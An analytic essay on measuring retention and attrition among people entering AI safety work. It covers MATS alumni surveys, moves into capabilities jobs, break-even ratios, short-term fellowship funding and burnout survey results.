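American education researchers have faced a similar problem. For years people repeated that about half of new teachers quit within five years. Shanker Blog's *Do Half Of New Teachers Leave The Profession Within Five Years?* traces the claim to Richard Ingersoll of the University of Pennsylvania, who estimated 46%. The government survey he used contacted teachers only once more, a year later, so he had to combine the leaving rates of different people in their first to fifth years of teaching. Such an estimate can't account for teachers who come back, and some studies suggest that 20% to 25% of those who leave eventually return.

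The National Center for Education Statistics followed the same group of about 2,000 new public school teachers every year from 2007–08 to 2011–12. At the end, only 17% were no longer teaching (Brenneman, 2015, *Education Week*). Another 3% had left and returned, and 10% had moved to a different school. The National Council on Teacher Quality noted that most earlier studies lost track of teachers who moved to another district or state.

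Better follow-up explains only part of the gap between 46% and 17%. The 17% figure covers the four years after a teacher's first year, while the 46% figure covers five years. The teachers in the newer study also started just before a recession, when people tend to keep their jobs. Allowing for the usual number of returns would lower Ingersoll's 46% only to about 35%. Still, following individual teachers revealed returns and moves between schools, which an estimate built from one-year checks can't do.

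An AI safety program could copy the basic design fairly cheaply. It would keep a list of everyone it accepted, including those who dropped out, add each new cohort, and never remove anyone. Alumni who lost touch with the program would then stay in the study. The US government's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* has worked this way since 1973. It draws people from a register of everyone with an American research doctorate, contacts them every two years, and adds a sample of about 10,000 recent graduates each time.

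The program would then check on everyone once a year, using more than one source. The doctorate survey contacts people online, by mail and by telephone, but only 65% responded in 2023. A training program has sources that a government survey lacks, such as former mentors, employers' staff pages and other alumni. At 15 minutes per person, checking all 631 MATS participants would take one employee about four weeks. Staff should note the source and date of each answer so that they don't treat a two-year-old LinkedIn entry as confirmation that someone is still in the field.

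Showing people their previous answers and asking what has changed also helps. The doctorate survey does this for some employment questions to save respondents effort. For a program, it would also reduce false departures, which occur when someone describes the same job differently in two successive years.

Follow-up records need separate dates for entry, exit and return. One person might finish the program in August 2023, begin safety work on a grant in January 2024, leave in January 2025, return in September 2025 and still be there in November 2026. Their first stay lasts 12 months, but they spend 26 of the 34 months after entry in the field. The Kaplan-Meier method only considers the first departure, so it would count them as gone for good. To show both first departures and returns, the program could publish the curve of first departures beside the share of entrants who are in the field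 on each anniversary of their entry. Career-years should be calculated from that share, because it includes people who came back.

As with BlueDot's course, totals at two dates can miss such movements. Chang and colleagues used the doctorate survey to follow recent science doctorate recipients who were employed in 2015, 2017 and 2019. In 2015, 49% of them worked in academia. By 2019, about 9% of the group had moved out of academia and 5% had moved in, so the net drop was four points even though nearly a fifth of the original academics had left. This survey still misses some moves because most of its questions cover a single week every two years. An alumni survey can avoid that by collecting the start and end month of every job since the last check.

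People who leave should get different questions from people who stay. The NCES study used separate questionnaires for current and former teachers. The questionnaire for former teachers covered what they were doing now, how they had decided to leave, how their new job compared with teaching, and whether they had applied for another teaching position. The last question is especially useful for AI safety because it helps separate people who wanted to stay but couldn't from people who wanted to leave. An interview soon after someone leaves, preferably with a person who doesn't work for the program, would get more detail than a form and rely less on memory.

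Drawing a separate Kaplan-Meier curve for each reason people leave, with other departures treated as censored, can overstate how many left for each reason. Suppose 100 people enter the field, and in each of two years 20% of those remaining leave for better-paid work and another 20% leave because their funding ends. After two years, 32 have left for each reason and 36 remain. The separate curves would give 36% for each reason, or 72% in all, when only 64% have left. This is because the method treats someone who has already gone to a better-paid job as if they could still lose a grant later. Counting how many of the original entrants left for each reason avoids the problem, as long as the program knows what happened to everyone.

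Each cohort needs its own retention curve, with the number of people still being tracked printed below it. Small cohorts will produce jagged curves, so a program may have to combine two or three years of entrants to get a usable estimate, after checking that their early leaving rates are similar. A program that began tracking in 2027 would not have five-year retention for that year's entrants until 2032, but it could get a rough figure for its 2022 entrants almost immediately by reconstructing their job histories, provided it tried to trace all of them.

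## Moves from AI safety into capabilities work

Alumni who leave AI safety to make models more powerful may undo part of what they contributed to the field, while those who leave for a job at a bank only stop contributing. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) lists among the main criticisms of training programs that they speed up AI by encouraging talented people who end up working on capabilities. The available figures show that between 1% and 10% of alumni do such work, but none of them measures how many left a safety job for it.

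### Four figures between 1% and 10%

The lowest figure comes from MATS's 2024 alumni survey, in which one of 72 respondents (1.4%) said they worked on capabilities. MATS originally published 7%, which matches five people, and then corrected it. Two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023–24, so they weren't in the cohorts the survey covered. Another two responded late, and including them would have raised the share to 4.1%.

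A count of one is very imprecise. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the share *p* at which a random sample of 72 would contain one such person or none only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁷² + 72*p*(1 − *p*)⁷¹ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 7.5%

The interval starts at about 0.04% and includes the 7% that the corrected figure replaced. It accounts only for chance, not for the 85 of 157 alumni who didn't reply. Alumni who had moved into capabilities work had a clear reason to ignore a safety program's questionnaire. If 10% of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

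Clay's estimate of 4.5%, or around 30 people, includes everyone at a leading AI company outside its safety teams, including any lawyers, policy staff and security engineers. It leaves out anyone who makes AI more powerful at a startup, a chip company or a university. Even if Clay classed all 30 as outside AI safety, they would make up less than a quarter of the roughly 129 fellows outside the field.

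The highest figure comes from a 2026 comment in the online discussion of Bergal's case for field-building. According to the commenter, MATS's long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. The commenter is probably Kidd, since the comment refers to "our alumni" and revises an estimate Kidd published in 2023. MATS doesn't seem to have published the data behind this ratio or its 80% figure.

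A ratio of 8 to 1 implies that a much larger share of alumni work on capabilities than the survey found. If the ratio describes the same people as MATS's 80% figure for alumni who graduated before 2025, 10% of them work on capabilities and the other 10% do something else. If the share had already been 10% in 2024, a random sample of 72 alumni would have included one or no capabilities workers only about 0.5% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The share may have grown since the survey, or it may only appear to have grown because alumni in capabilities jobs avoided the survey or because the career data use a broader definition of capabilities work.

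| Source | People covered | What counts as capabilities work | Share | Safety workers per capabilities worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 respondents | Respondent chose that category | 1.4% | 56, or 35 without independent researchers |
| The same, with two late replies | 74 respondents | The same | 4.1% | About 19 |
| Clay | 647 current and former fellows | Job at a leading AI company outside a safety team | 4.5% | About 18 |
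| MATS career data, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | About 10%, inferred | 8 |

The 2025 MATS survey results show how many respondents were at frontier companies but not what they did there, so we can't tell from the survey whether they had moved into capabilities work.

None of these shares is an attrition rate, because some of the people counted may never have worked in AI safety. Suppose that of 100 alumni, 80 work in safety, 10 in capabilities and 10 elsewhere. If all 10 in capabilities once had safety jobs and the 10 elsewhere never did, then 10 of the 90 people who entered safety (11%) have moved to capabilities. If the 10 in capabilities went there straight from the program, the rate is 0%. MATS admits many people with a background in machine learning, so some of its alumni in capabilities may have returned to their earlier careers.

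### Which jobs count

The MATS survey let people choose more than one category. When asked how safety staff at AI companies had answered, MATS said they had generally chosen alignment or control, and some had also chosen capabilities. So the one person behind the 1.4% could also be counted in the 49% working on alignment or control. MATS doesn't say which of its three capabilities alumni this person is. If it is the one at the startup incubator, many people wouldn't count that as capabilities work, which would make the true count zero.

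Some alignment work also makes products better. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers developed it to steer models toward what people want, but it also turned systems that continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which brought in customers and investment. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd compared capabilities work to a plane's engine and safety work to its steering, and said that once people saw the plane would land where they wanted, they wanted a faster engine. Kidd concluded that "all safety work is capabilities work". Kidd was evenly split, however, on whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily, since someone else would probably have developed it soon.

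Judged by their main aim, the researchers who developed RLHF did safety work, but that test can't show whether the work did any good.

Staff can also change teams without changing employers, and job titles often hide it. One MATS alumnus described an upcoming job at Anthropic as "Member of Technical Staff", on a team that studies how models go wrong. Someone who trains the company's next model could have the same title. A program that checked only this person's employer and title each year could therefore miss a move into capabilities work.

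Company reorganizations make teams an even less reliable guide to who works on safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice president in July 2026 as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reports that the new executive would oversee both groups. Such a merger may not change anyone's daily work, but it could make safety teams harder to recognize, and Clay's method relied on recognizing them.

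A program can report unclear jobs separately. Suppose 60 of 100 alumni clearly work on safety, five clearly work on capabilities, and 15 have jobs at AI companies that outsiders can't classify. The ratio of safety to capabilities workers is 15 to 1 if all 15 do safety work and 3 to 1 if they all do capabilities work. Reporting a single ratio would hide this range. Asking the 15 how they split their time between the two would narrow it more than searching LinkedIn.

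### Moves in 2025 and 2026

The clearest publicly reported move toward capabilities work is Tamay Besiroglu's. In 2022 he co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported in April that he was leaving to lead Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Dyos calls Epoch an AI governance institution, though some would class its work as neutral measurement. In the argument that followed among effective altruists, one commenter wrote that Mechanize's founders didn't find the case for AI risk strong. If so, the move reflected a change of mind or a long-standing disagreement, and better pay at safety nonprofits would not have prevented it.

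Joe Carlsmith's move is harder to classify. Carlsmith joined the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 2019 and later led a team that investigated how much is at stake in advanced AI. Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the new job involved helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets out how it should behave. Making the model behave well is safety work, but a model's character is also part of what the company sells. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes the world more dangerous could reasonably object to the job whatever its aim.

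Other researchers changed employers and stayed in the field. Andrea Vallone moved to Anthropic after three years at OpenAI, where she had led research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). In late August 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team, planning to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public won't support restraint while it can't see what happens inside the companies. He would count as a departure in a record of Anthropic's safety staff, although he remains in AI safety.

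Jacob Coxon's resignation, the best-known of 2026, was from a capabilities job. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mathrubhumi. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon quit in September, accusing both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead but expected competitive pressure to lead to corners being cut. His resignation would count as a move into AI safety only if he took a job in the field.

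These cases show that people move in several directions, but not how often, because reporters tend to cover founders and people who resign in protest. The two MATS alumni who described pretraining work at Anthropic in the 2024 survey took those jobs without any press coverage, and they are probably more typical of alumni than the people in the news.

### What draws people in

Pay is the most obvious attraction of capabilities work. Kidd wrote in 2023 that MATS deliberately paid much less than its typical participant could earn in an industry internship, to discourage people who weren't motivated by safety. The survey suggests that this worked to some extent, since 30% of alumni would have taken part for no stipend. But people who accept low pay early in their careers may need more money later, for example to support a family.

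Company equity can also make leaving expensive. Coxon told Axios that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees don't own any until they have stayed six. He still had equity from OpenAI. Safety staff at the same companies can receive equity too, so equity better explains why people join and stay at AI companies than why they choose capabilities work there. The MATS alumnus who was about to join Anthropic's safety research planned to build up experience, credentials and savings, which would later make it easier to move to another team.

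A shortage of computing power should push some safety researchers toward AI companies much more than others, depending on what they study. MATS offered each summer 2026 fellow a compute budget of $12,000, which is tiny for a company that trains frontier models. Kidd argued on The Cognitive Revolution that researchers who study what happens inside models don't need the newest ones, because freely available models are now good enough. Kidd thought access to the newest models mattered more for research on how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones.

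AI companies also offer colleagues. In the 2024 survey, 82% of MATS alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value. One respondent described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". People who finish a fellowship and then work alone on a grant lose those peers, and a job at an AI company can immediately give them new ones.

Some people take capabilities jobs because they can't find a safety job. Participants in online discussions of field-building describe graduates who applied for both kinds of work and took whichever they could get. One recalls MATS participants joking that they would have to work on capabilities if no safety job came up. These are anecdotes, but they are plausible because the two kinds of work require many of the same skills. In a 2023 post, Kidd counts some of these moves as successes, provided that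 alumni do more safety-relevant work in industry or gain skills that get them hired for it later. That is reasonable for alumni who return to safety work, but a program has to keep tracking them to find out whether they do.

Of the attractions of capabilities work, programs may find it hardest to counter the belief that safety is best pursued inside a leading company. According to Fortune (2026), the theory is that no rival will act as responsibly, so the responsible company has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. Someone who accepts this can regard helping to make a model more powerful as safety work. Selecting applicants for their concern about catastrophic risk, as MATS does, therefore won't stop them from moving to capabilities work, because they can do so without changing their motives.

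The argument depends on whether being at the frontier gives a company influence that it uses well. Kidd describes one way this could happen. If a company sells a safer model that performs nearly as well as the best, its competitors lose their excuse for not doing the same, and governments can hold them to that standard. Kidd still calls the current race reckless and thinks companies are racing mainly to make money. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped by the same reasoning, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue but expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop.

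### Whether the gains outweigh the harm

Defenders of training programs argue that safety is the smaller field, so each additional person makes more difference there. In one commenter's invented example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program sends 500 people into each group. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

An improved ratio alone doesn't show that a program does more good than harm. With those starting numbers, a program that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would still improve the ratio very slightly, to 9.9 to 1, but few people would want to fund it. Whether a program helps depends on how much harm each capabilities worker does compared with the good each safety worker does.

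If *S* alumni work on safety and do an average amount of good *g*, and *C* alumni work on capabilities and do an average amount of harm *h*, then

net effect = *S* × *g* − *C* × *h*

which is positive as long as *h* ÷ *g* is less than *S* ÷ *C*. At 8 to 1, the program does net harm only if one capabilities worker does more than eight times as much harm as one safety worker does good. On Clay's figures the threshold is about 18, and on the 2024 survey's it is 56.

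To put numbers on the defenders' argument about field size, suppose a 1% increase in capabilities researchers does as much harm as a 1% increase in safety researchers does good. With 10,000 people in capabilities and 1,000 in safety, 100 capabilities researchers would cancel out 10 safety researchers, so the harm from each capabilities researcher (*h*) would be a tenth of the good from each safety researcher (*g*). The capabilities workers in an 8 to 1 program would then offset only about 1% of its benefit. To cancel all of it, a 1% increase in capabilities researchers would have to do 80 times as much harm as a 1% increase in safety researchers does good.

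In 2023, Kidd estimated that one additional MATS participant working in safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, arguing that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation and that safety has more easy problems left. In the 2026 comment, Kidd raised the estimate to about 100 but said 10 was also reasonable.

These estimates compare alumni with typical capabilities researchers, and alumni may not be typical. Two of the three capabilities alumni listed by MATS worked on pretraining at Anthropic, which is close to what critics fear most. Suppose such a person advances capabilities as much as 50 typical researchers, a number invented for illustration. On Kidd's 2023 estimate, they would offset the good done by five to ten safety workers, a range that includes the break-even point of eight. On the newer estimate of 100, they would offset only half the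 good done by one safety worker. A program could therefore look very safe by one measure and marginal by another.

Critics also object to counting everyone in the first group as a benefit. A commenter in the same discussion distinguished methods that keep today's models in line from methods that would still work on systems far more intelligent than people. If the first kind makes models easier to sell and never leads to the second, it may do more harm than good, even though the people doing it have safety jobs. The break-even rule can include this. Suppose each safety worker also speeds up capabilities by a fraction *k* of what a capabilities worker does. Then the program does net harm if

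*h* ÷ *g* > *S* ÷ (*C* + *k* × *S*)

| Capabilities effect of each safety worker (*k*) | Break-even point at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |

At *k* = 0.25, the break-even point would be only 4 even if no alumni ever went into capabilities. The side effects of safety work can therefore matter more than the number of people who leave it, and a program that wanted to limit harm might do better to focus on choosing its research topics carefully than on where a tenth of its alumni end up. Kidd would reply that capable models also made some safety research possible, including work on keeping untrustworthy systems under control. That benefit belongs in *g*, and nobody has measured *g* or *k*.

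Averages also mislead if a few people matter far more than the rest. A critical commenter on Bergal's essay pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic owe something to early efforts to get people thinking about AI risk, and suggested that field-building may have done net harm if you count them. Bergal replied that you would then also have to credit those efforts with the whole movement to prevent catastrophe. Bergal also expects field-building to speed up AI much less from now on, because so much money and talent flows into AI for other reasons. That seems right for an ordinary graduate who joins a company of thousands, but less so for someone who starts a new company.

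The largest omission from the break-even rule is what alumni would have done without the program. The 8 to 1 ratio describes where they are, and a program's effect is the difference it made to that. Both alternatives below are invented:

| Per 100 alumni | With the program | Without it, first case | Without it, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| In safety | 80 | 50 | 76 |
| In capabilities | 10 | 25 | 2 |
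| Elsewhere | 10 | 25 | 22 |
| Effect of the program | | 30 more in safety, 15 fewer in capabilities | 4 more in safety, 8 more in capabilities |

Both cases produce the same 8 to 1 ratio. In the first, the program reduces the number of people working on capabilities, so it helps no matter how harmful that work is. In the second, it does net harm if a capabilities worker does more than half as much harm as a safety worker does good.

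Kidd's account of MATS is closer to the first case. The typical participant in 2023 was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Kidd believed that most would have worked in AI anyway. In a more recent comment, he describes a different alternative to MATS, in which junior researchers apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. If most of them would have done that, MATS adds fewer people to the field than the first case suggests, and more of its benefit comes from making them better researchers. The second case is a greater risk for an introductory course aimed at students who had never considered working in AI.

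Companies would also have filled most of these capabilities jobs with someone else. If an alumnus on a pretraining team is only slightly better than the next candidate, the harm they add is small. The same reasoning reduces the good done by someone who takes a safety job that had plenty of strong applicants, so it doesn't clearly favor either side.

The 8 to 1 ratio also comes from a young group of alumni and may not last. If 3% of those in safety moved to capabilities each year and nobody moved back or left for other work, 80 people in safety and 10 in capabilities would become about 59 and 31 after ten years, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The program's total effect would be better than the final ratio suggests, because the original 80 would still have done many years of safety work. But those who moved would bring up to ten years of experience, making them more useful to an AI company than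 when they finished the program.

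## Leaving because no lasting job follows

Some alumni who want to stay in AI safety leave because their money runs out before they find a job. A fellowship usually pays for a few months of work, and the next position is often temporary too. People may therefore have to compete for a place several times before they get a permanent one, and they can drop out each time.

Whether someone who finds no lasting job counts as leaving the field depends on when a study counts them as having entered it. Suppose someone does a three-month fellowship and a six-month extension, finds no job afterwards and goes back to software engineering. A study would record them as leaving after nine months if it counts paid research as AI safety work, but as never having entered if it starts counting at the first job. The second method would therefore miss many of the people who leave for this reason.

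### The steps after a fellowship

The first hurdle is getting an extension. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 applicants for its spring 2024 extension. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. A fellow whose research was going well could still fail to get funding. Extensions have since become longer, and most MATS fellows now do one.

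People who want to continue independent research after that need another grant. Open Philanthropy has described its career transition grants as one-off by default, so recipients can't count on a second. Zsolt Kelly-Bene, who has written about job insecurity in AI safety, notes that MATS's co-director described participants living on this kind of funding as "effectively self-employed".

Short terms make even good odds of renewal add up to a high leaving rate. If each position lasts *m* months and a person has a chance *r* of finding another when it ends, then

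yearly leaving rate = 1 − *r*^(12/*m*)

| Chance of finding another position | 6-month positions | 12-month positions | 24-month positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 20% | 11% |
| 90% | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 95% | 10% | 5% | 3% |

The formula assumes that everyone has the same chance of renewal and that nobody gets a permanent job, so it overestimates how quickly a whole cohort would leave. But it shows how much grant length matters. With an 80% chance of renewal, moving from six-month to two-year grants would cut the annual leaving rate from 36% to 11%, though a funder with a fixed budget could then support fewer new people.

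Some alumni do a second fellowship instead. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay found that 72 of the 647 fellows (11.1%) had done another fellowship afterwards. Eighty (12.4%) had done one beforehand, and 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other, before or after. This surprised Clay, because none of the nine programs is meant to be much more senior than most of the others. The share who went on to another fellowship was 20.2% at ERA (17 of 84 people), 19.4% at Talos and 6.9% at MATS.

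The 11.1% is probably too low, because Clay's dataset includes current fellows, who haven't yet had a chance to do another fellowship. If 100 of the people in it were current fellows, the share among former fellows would be 13%. Clay also thinks people are less likely to list their less competitive fellowships on LinkedIn. Some people also repeat the same program, and a commenter under Clay's post estimated that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

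Fellows can't count on getting a second fellowship, though. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, accepts about 3% of applicants. It lists Anthropic's fellowship alongside DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute as places its alumni have gone on to work. Readers could easily mistake that fellowship, another temporary position, for a lasting job.

A PhD offers several years of funding, more than most other steps toward a career in AI safety. However, most universities admit students only once a year, so a fellow may need money for the months between the fellowship and the PhD. A PhD also postpones the job search, and a student whose supervisor works on something else may gradually stop working on safety.

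### Five months after an extension

The 18 people who answered MATS's follow-up five months after the spring 2024 extension, half of the 36 participants, were in these situations:

| Main situation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD | 4 | 22% |
| Job at an established organization | About 3 | About 17% |
| Unemployed | 3 | 17% |
| Other, including one founder of a safety organization | About 2 | About 11% |

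Eleven of the 18 were working full time on AI safety, and another four did some safety-related work. A program could therefore report that 61% or 83% of them were in the field, depending on whether it counted those four, even though only about three had jobs at established organizations. MATS elsewhere reports that 6% of them, or one person, worked at a technical safety organization.

Toward the end of the extension, 16 participants described their plans, and almost all wanted to join an existing safety organization as their first or second choice. Many were aiming for a leading AI company. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded, though one person did get a technical job outside safety at such a company.

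The 17% unemployment figure is very uncertain. It is based on three people out of 18, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 41%. Data are also missing for half of the participants, so the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the missing participants were unemployed, to 58%, if all of them were. Five months may also be too soon to judge, because applications take time and someone without a job in December could have found one in February.

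The three weren't necessarily all out of work because of a shortage of jobs. MATS partly blamed a "gap between available safety positions and number of interested researchers", but it also mentioned a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised program into industry, and weaker technical skills or research experience among some participants. Participants outside the US had also often worried about visas, and more jobs in Berkeley wouldn't help those who can't legally work there.

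### Fellowship places and jobs

Fellowships may now offer more places each year than there are jobs in the whole field. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that organizations working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff, with 600 in technical work and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. People who run talent programs expected research fellowships to take 2,000 to 2,500 participants in 2026, and programs for journalists, founders, policy staff and others to take about 300 more.

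The 1,100 figure counts people in posts at one time, while the 2,000 to 2,500 figure counts places that programs fill over a year, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the number of fellows per job. If each place lasts three months, 2,250 places a year amount to about 560 fellows at any given moment, or one for every two staff. Even 560 is too high as a count of full-time fellows, because the projection includes SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which people can combine with a job or a degree.

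A fairer comparison is between people looking for jobs and the jobs that open up each year:

yearly openings = existing posts × (growth rate + leaving rate)

McAleese found that technical staff had grown by 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate and 10% of staff left each year, there would be about 340 openings a year for every 1,100 posts. If half of the 2,250 fellowship places went to people who wanted a full-time safety job straight away, there would be about 1,125 such people, or 3.3 for each opening.

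The result depends heavily on the size of the field, and 1,100 is probably too low. McAleese's list left out some organizations, and McAleese agreed with a commenter who works on technical safety at a university that many people do safety work at institutions that don't describe themselves as safety organizations. The list also overcounts in places. It includes Apart Research twice among the technical organizations, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It counts 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a commenter from the centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

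Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field and found no reasonably reliable estimate of its size for 2026. Dewi Erwan gave a figure of two to three thousand people in October but published no method. The field is unlikely to have doubled in the 13 months after McAleese's estimate, so most of the difference probably comes from whom each figure includes.

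| Full-time posts in the field | Openings a year | Job seekers per opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 340 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 620 | 1.8 |
| 3,000 | 930 | 1.2 |

Even the last row is optimistic for fellows, because many openings go to experienced people who never did a fellowship. If half of the openings do, there would be 2.4 job seekers for each remaining one. Also, if 1,125 people look for work and 620 find it, the other 505 will compete with the next year's fellows unless they give up. A shortage of jobs can therefore get worse even while the field is growing quickly.

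Jobs at established groups can also end. McAleese lists three technical groups, with about 25 full-time staff in total, that closed in 2024. One was the technical team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to advocacy. Even a permanent job at a nonprofit may end if the nonprofit doesn't get its next grant.

### Whom organizations hire

Employers in AI safety complain of a shortage of talent while some fellows can't find work. Interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them on the technical side, help explain why. John Teichman conducted the interviews for MATS in late 2025 and found that organizations lack senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organization may have money for another researcher and still not hire one.

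Organizations respond by hiring people who need very little supervision. Because a bad hire would do them serious harm, they give the most weight to having worked directly with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from someone whose judgment they trust. They learn less from credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship can provide this kind of evidence, since a mentor watches someone work for three months. But some interviewees said three months was too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. An extension or second fellowship gives employers longer to find out, so it may be a useful step toward a job even for someone who has already learned the skills.

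Fellows have a harder time getting jobs at leading AI companies than the companies' size suggests. Many of the jobs building safety measures into products go to existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. The work also requires senior software skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. Fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they specialize in something like evaluating language models.

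AI may also reduce the number of jobs for beginners. Interviewees expected employers to need fewer junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's ideas within two to five years, as AI systems take over that work and experienced engineers get more out of those systems. If they are right, today's openings don't reliably predict the job prospects of someone who starts a fellowship in 2027. However, Teichman's report summarizes impressions, and when a reader asked how accurate MATS's similar 2024 report had proved, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. The interviews also don't measure how many qualified people employers turned away.

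Some fellows could stay in the field by changing roles. Żurek reports that organizations struggle to find research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their projects. He adds that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Operations jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's requirements, partly because they don't know the field well enough. Fellows already have that knowledge, though many openings call for senior operations experience that a recent graduate won't have.

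Competition seems to remove some strong candidates as well as weak ones, so the field may lose good people when those it rejects give up. Żurek points out that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, and that fellowship staff often have very little time for each application. Someone who has to pass four such selections in two years may well fail one through bad luck.

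### Temporary posts or an ordinary career change

In a discussion of mental health in the field, Kelly-Bene argues that high retention figures may hide this insecurity. Kelly-Bene cites the comparison between fellowship places and full-time staff, the repeat fellowships in Clay's data, the high share of MATS fellows who go on to extensions, and the MATS follow-up, in which more people were doing independent research than had jobs at organizations. Since MATS still reports that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety, Kelly-Bene concludes that "retention means circulation among temporary positions more than stable placement."

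Kelly-Bene compares this to academia, where many researchers move between postdoctoral contracts and some eventually leave. Some AI safety fellowships pay better than postdoctoral jobs, but postdocs are generally funded for years at a time, while fellows may be funded for months. Kelly-Bene adds that such short-term funding would be especially hard for people changing careers in their thirties or forties, who have less room in their lives for it. If the comparison is right, the scientists who began publishing in 2010, about a tenth of whom left each year, may be a better guide to how long people stay in AI safety than the small groups of committed effective altruists, who mostly stayed.

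A commenter under *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is less concerned about repeat fellowships and sees them as a normal part of changing careers. If a fellowship is "career transition funding + mentorship", the commenter argues, it makes sense that some people will need about three months of it and others about six, while others will change careers later or not at all. Another commenter, who had identified the repeat participants at MATS, compared them to students who do several internships before they graduate.

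Clay's numbers fit this view better than Kelly-Bene's. Even if all 72 people who did a later fellowship were still in it, they would make up only 14% of the roughly 518 people Clay counted as in the field. Most people in the field could be in temporary posts only if many others were on extensions, grants or fixed-term contracts, and Clay's published results don't show how many were. Clay found that most people working in AI safety were at nonprofits, but nonprofit jobs can be permanent or temporary.

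The MATS follow-up gives Kelly-Bene's argument more support, because a third of the group were independent researchers and only about a sixth had jobs at organizations. But it covers only 18 people at one point soon after their funding ended, when many would probably be between positions whichever account is right. Temporary posts seem likely to be common in the first year or two after a fellowship, but it is much less certain that people stay in them longer.

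To separate the two accounts, a program would have to record what kind of position each person holds as well as whether they are in the field. In this invented example, 80 of 100 alumni are in the field every year under both accounts:

| Years since first fellowship | Career change: lasting posts | Career change: temporary posts | Circulation: lasting posts | Circulation: temporary posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
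| 1 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 25 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 70 | 10 | 35 | 45 |

A program that published only the share in the field would report 80% three times in both cases, which would not show how many people were likely to leave next. If six-month positions have 80% odds of renewal, people in temporary posts have a 36% chance of leaving each year. About four of the ten temporary workers in the first case would then leave in the fourth year, compared with about 16 of the 45 in the second.

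Knowing when positions end would also help. If people leave because their jobs are insecure, departures should cluster in the months after a grant or contract runs out, and people with permanent jobs should leave at a much lower rate. Programs would still need to ask those who left whether they had looked for another safety job, as the survey of former teachers did, since some people choose the end of a grant as a convenient time to go. They could also ask people in a second fellowship whether they had turned down a job to do it. One reader of Clay's post wondered how many repeat fellows mainly needed the money rather than the mentorship. Those people might do just as well with a grant, which would free up a place for someone else.

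Kelly-Bene found no census that distinguishes permanent staff from people on fellowships, grants or fixed-term contracts, although 80,000 Hours has collected career data since 2024. Kelly-Bene proposes surveying new entrants about how their funding has turned into employment, and considers this cheap. Using Clay's dataset would be an even quicker start. In two or three days, someone with access to it could look up all 72 people who did a later fellowship and count how many of those who finished it at least a year ago have since held the same safety job for a year or more.

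## Burnout, family changes and changes of cause

Some people with secure jobs in AI safety still leave because they burn out, have children, follow a partner to another city, or stop believing that the work does any good. The main figure on burnout comes from a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, whose founder, Spencer Greenberg, presented the results on an 80,000 Hours podcast. Of the respondents, 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological challenges of their work.

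### Who answered the survey

Respondents picked their problems from a list, and the median respondent picked six. Trouble switching off after work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough) at 60% and burnout at 59%. Greenberg used "burnout" for anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function, so the 59% includes people with fairly mild problems. Very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

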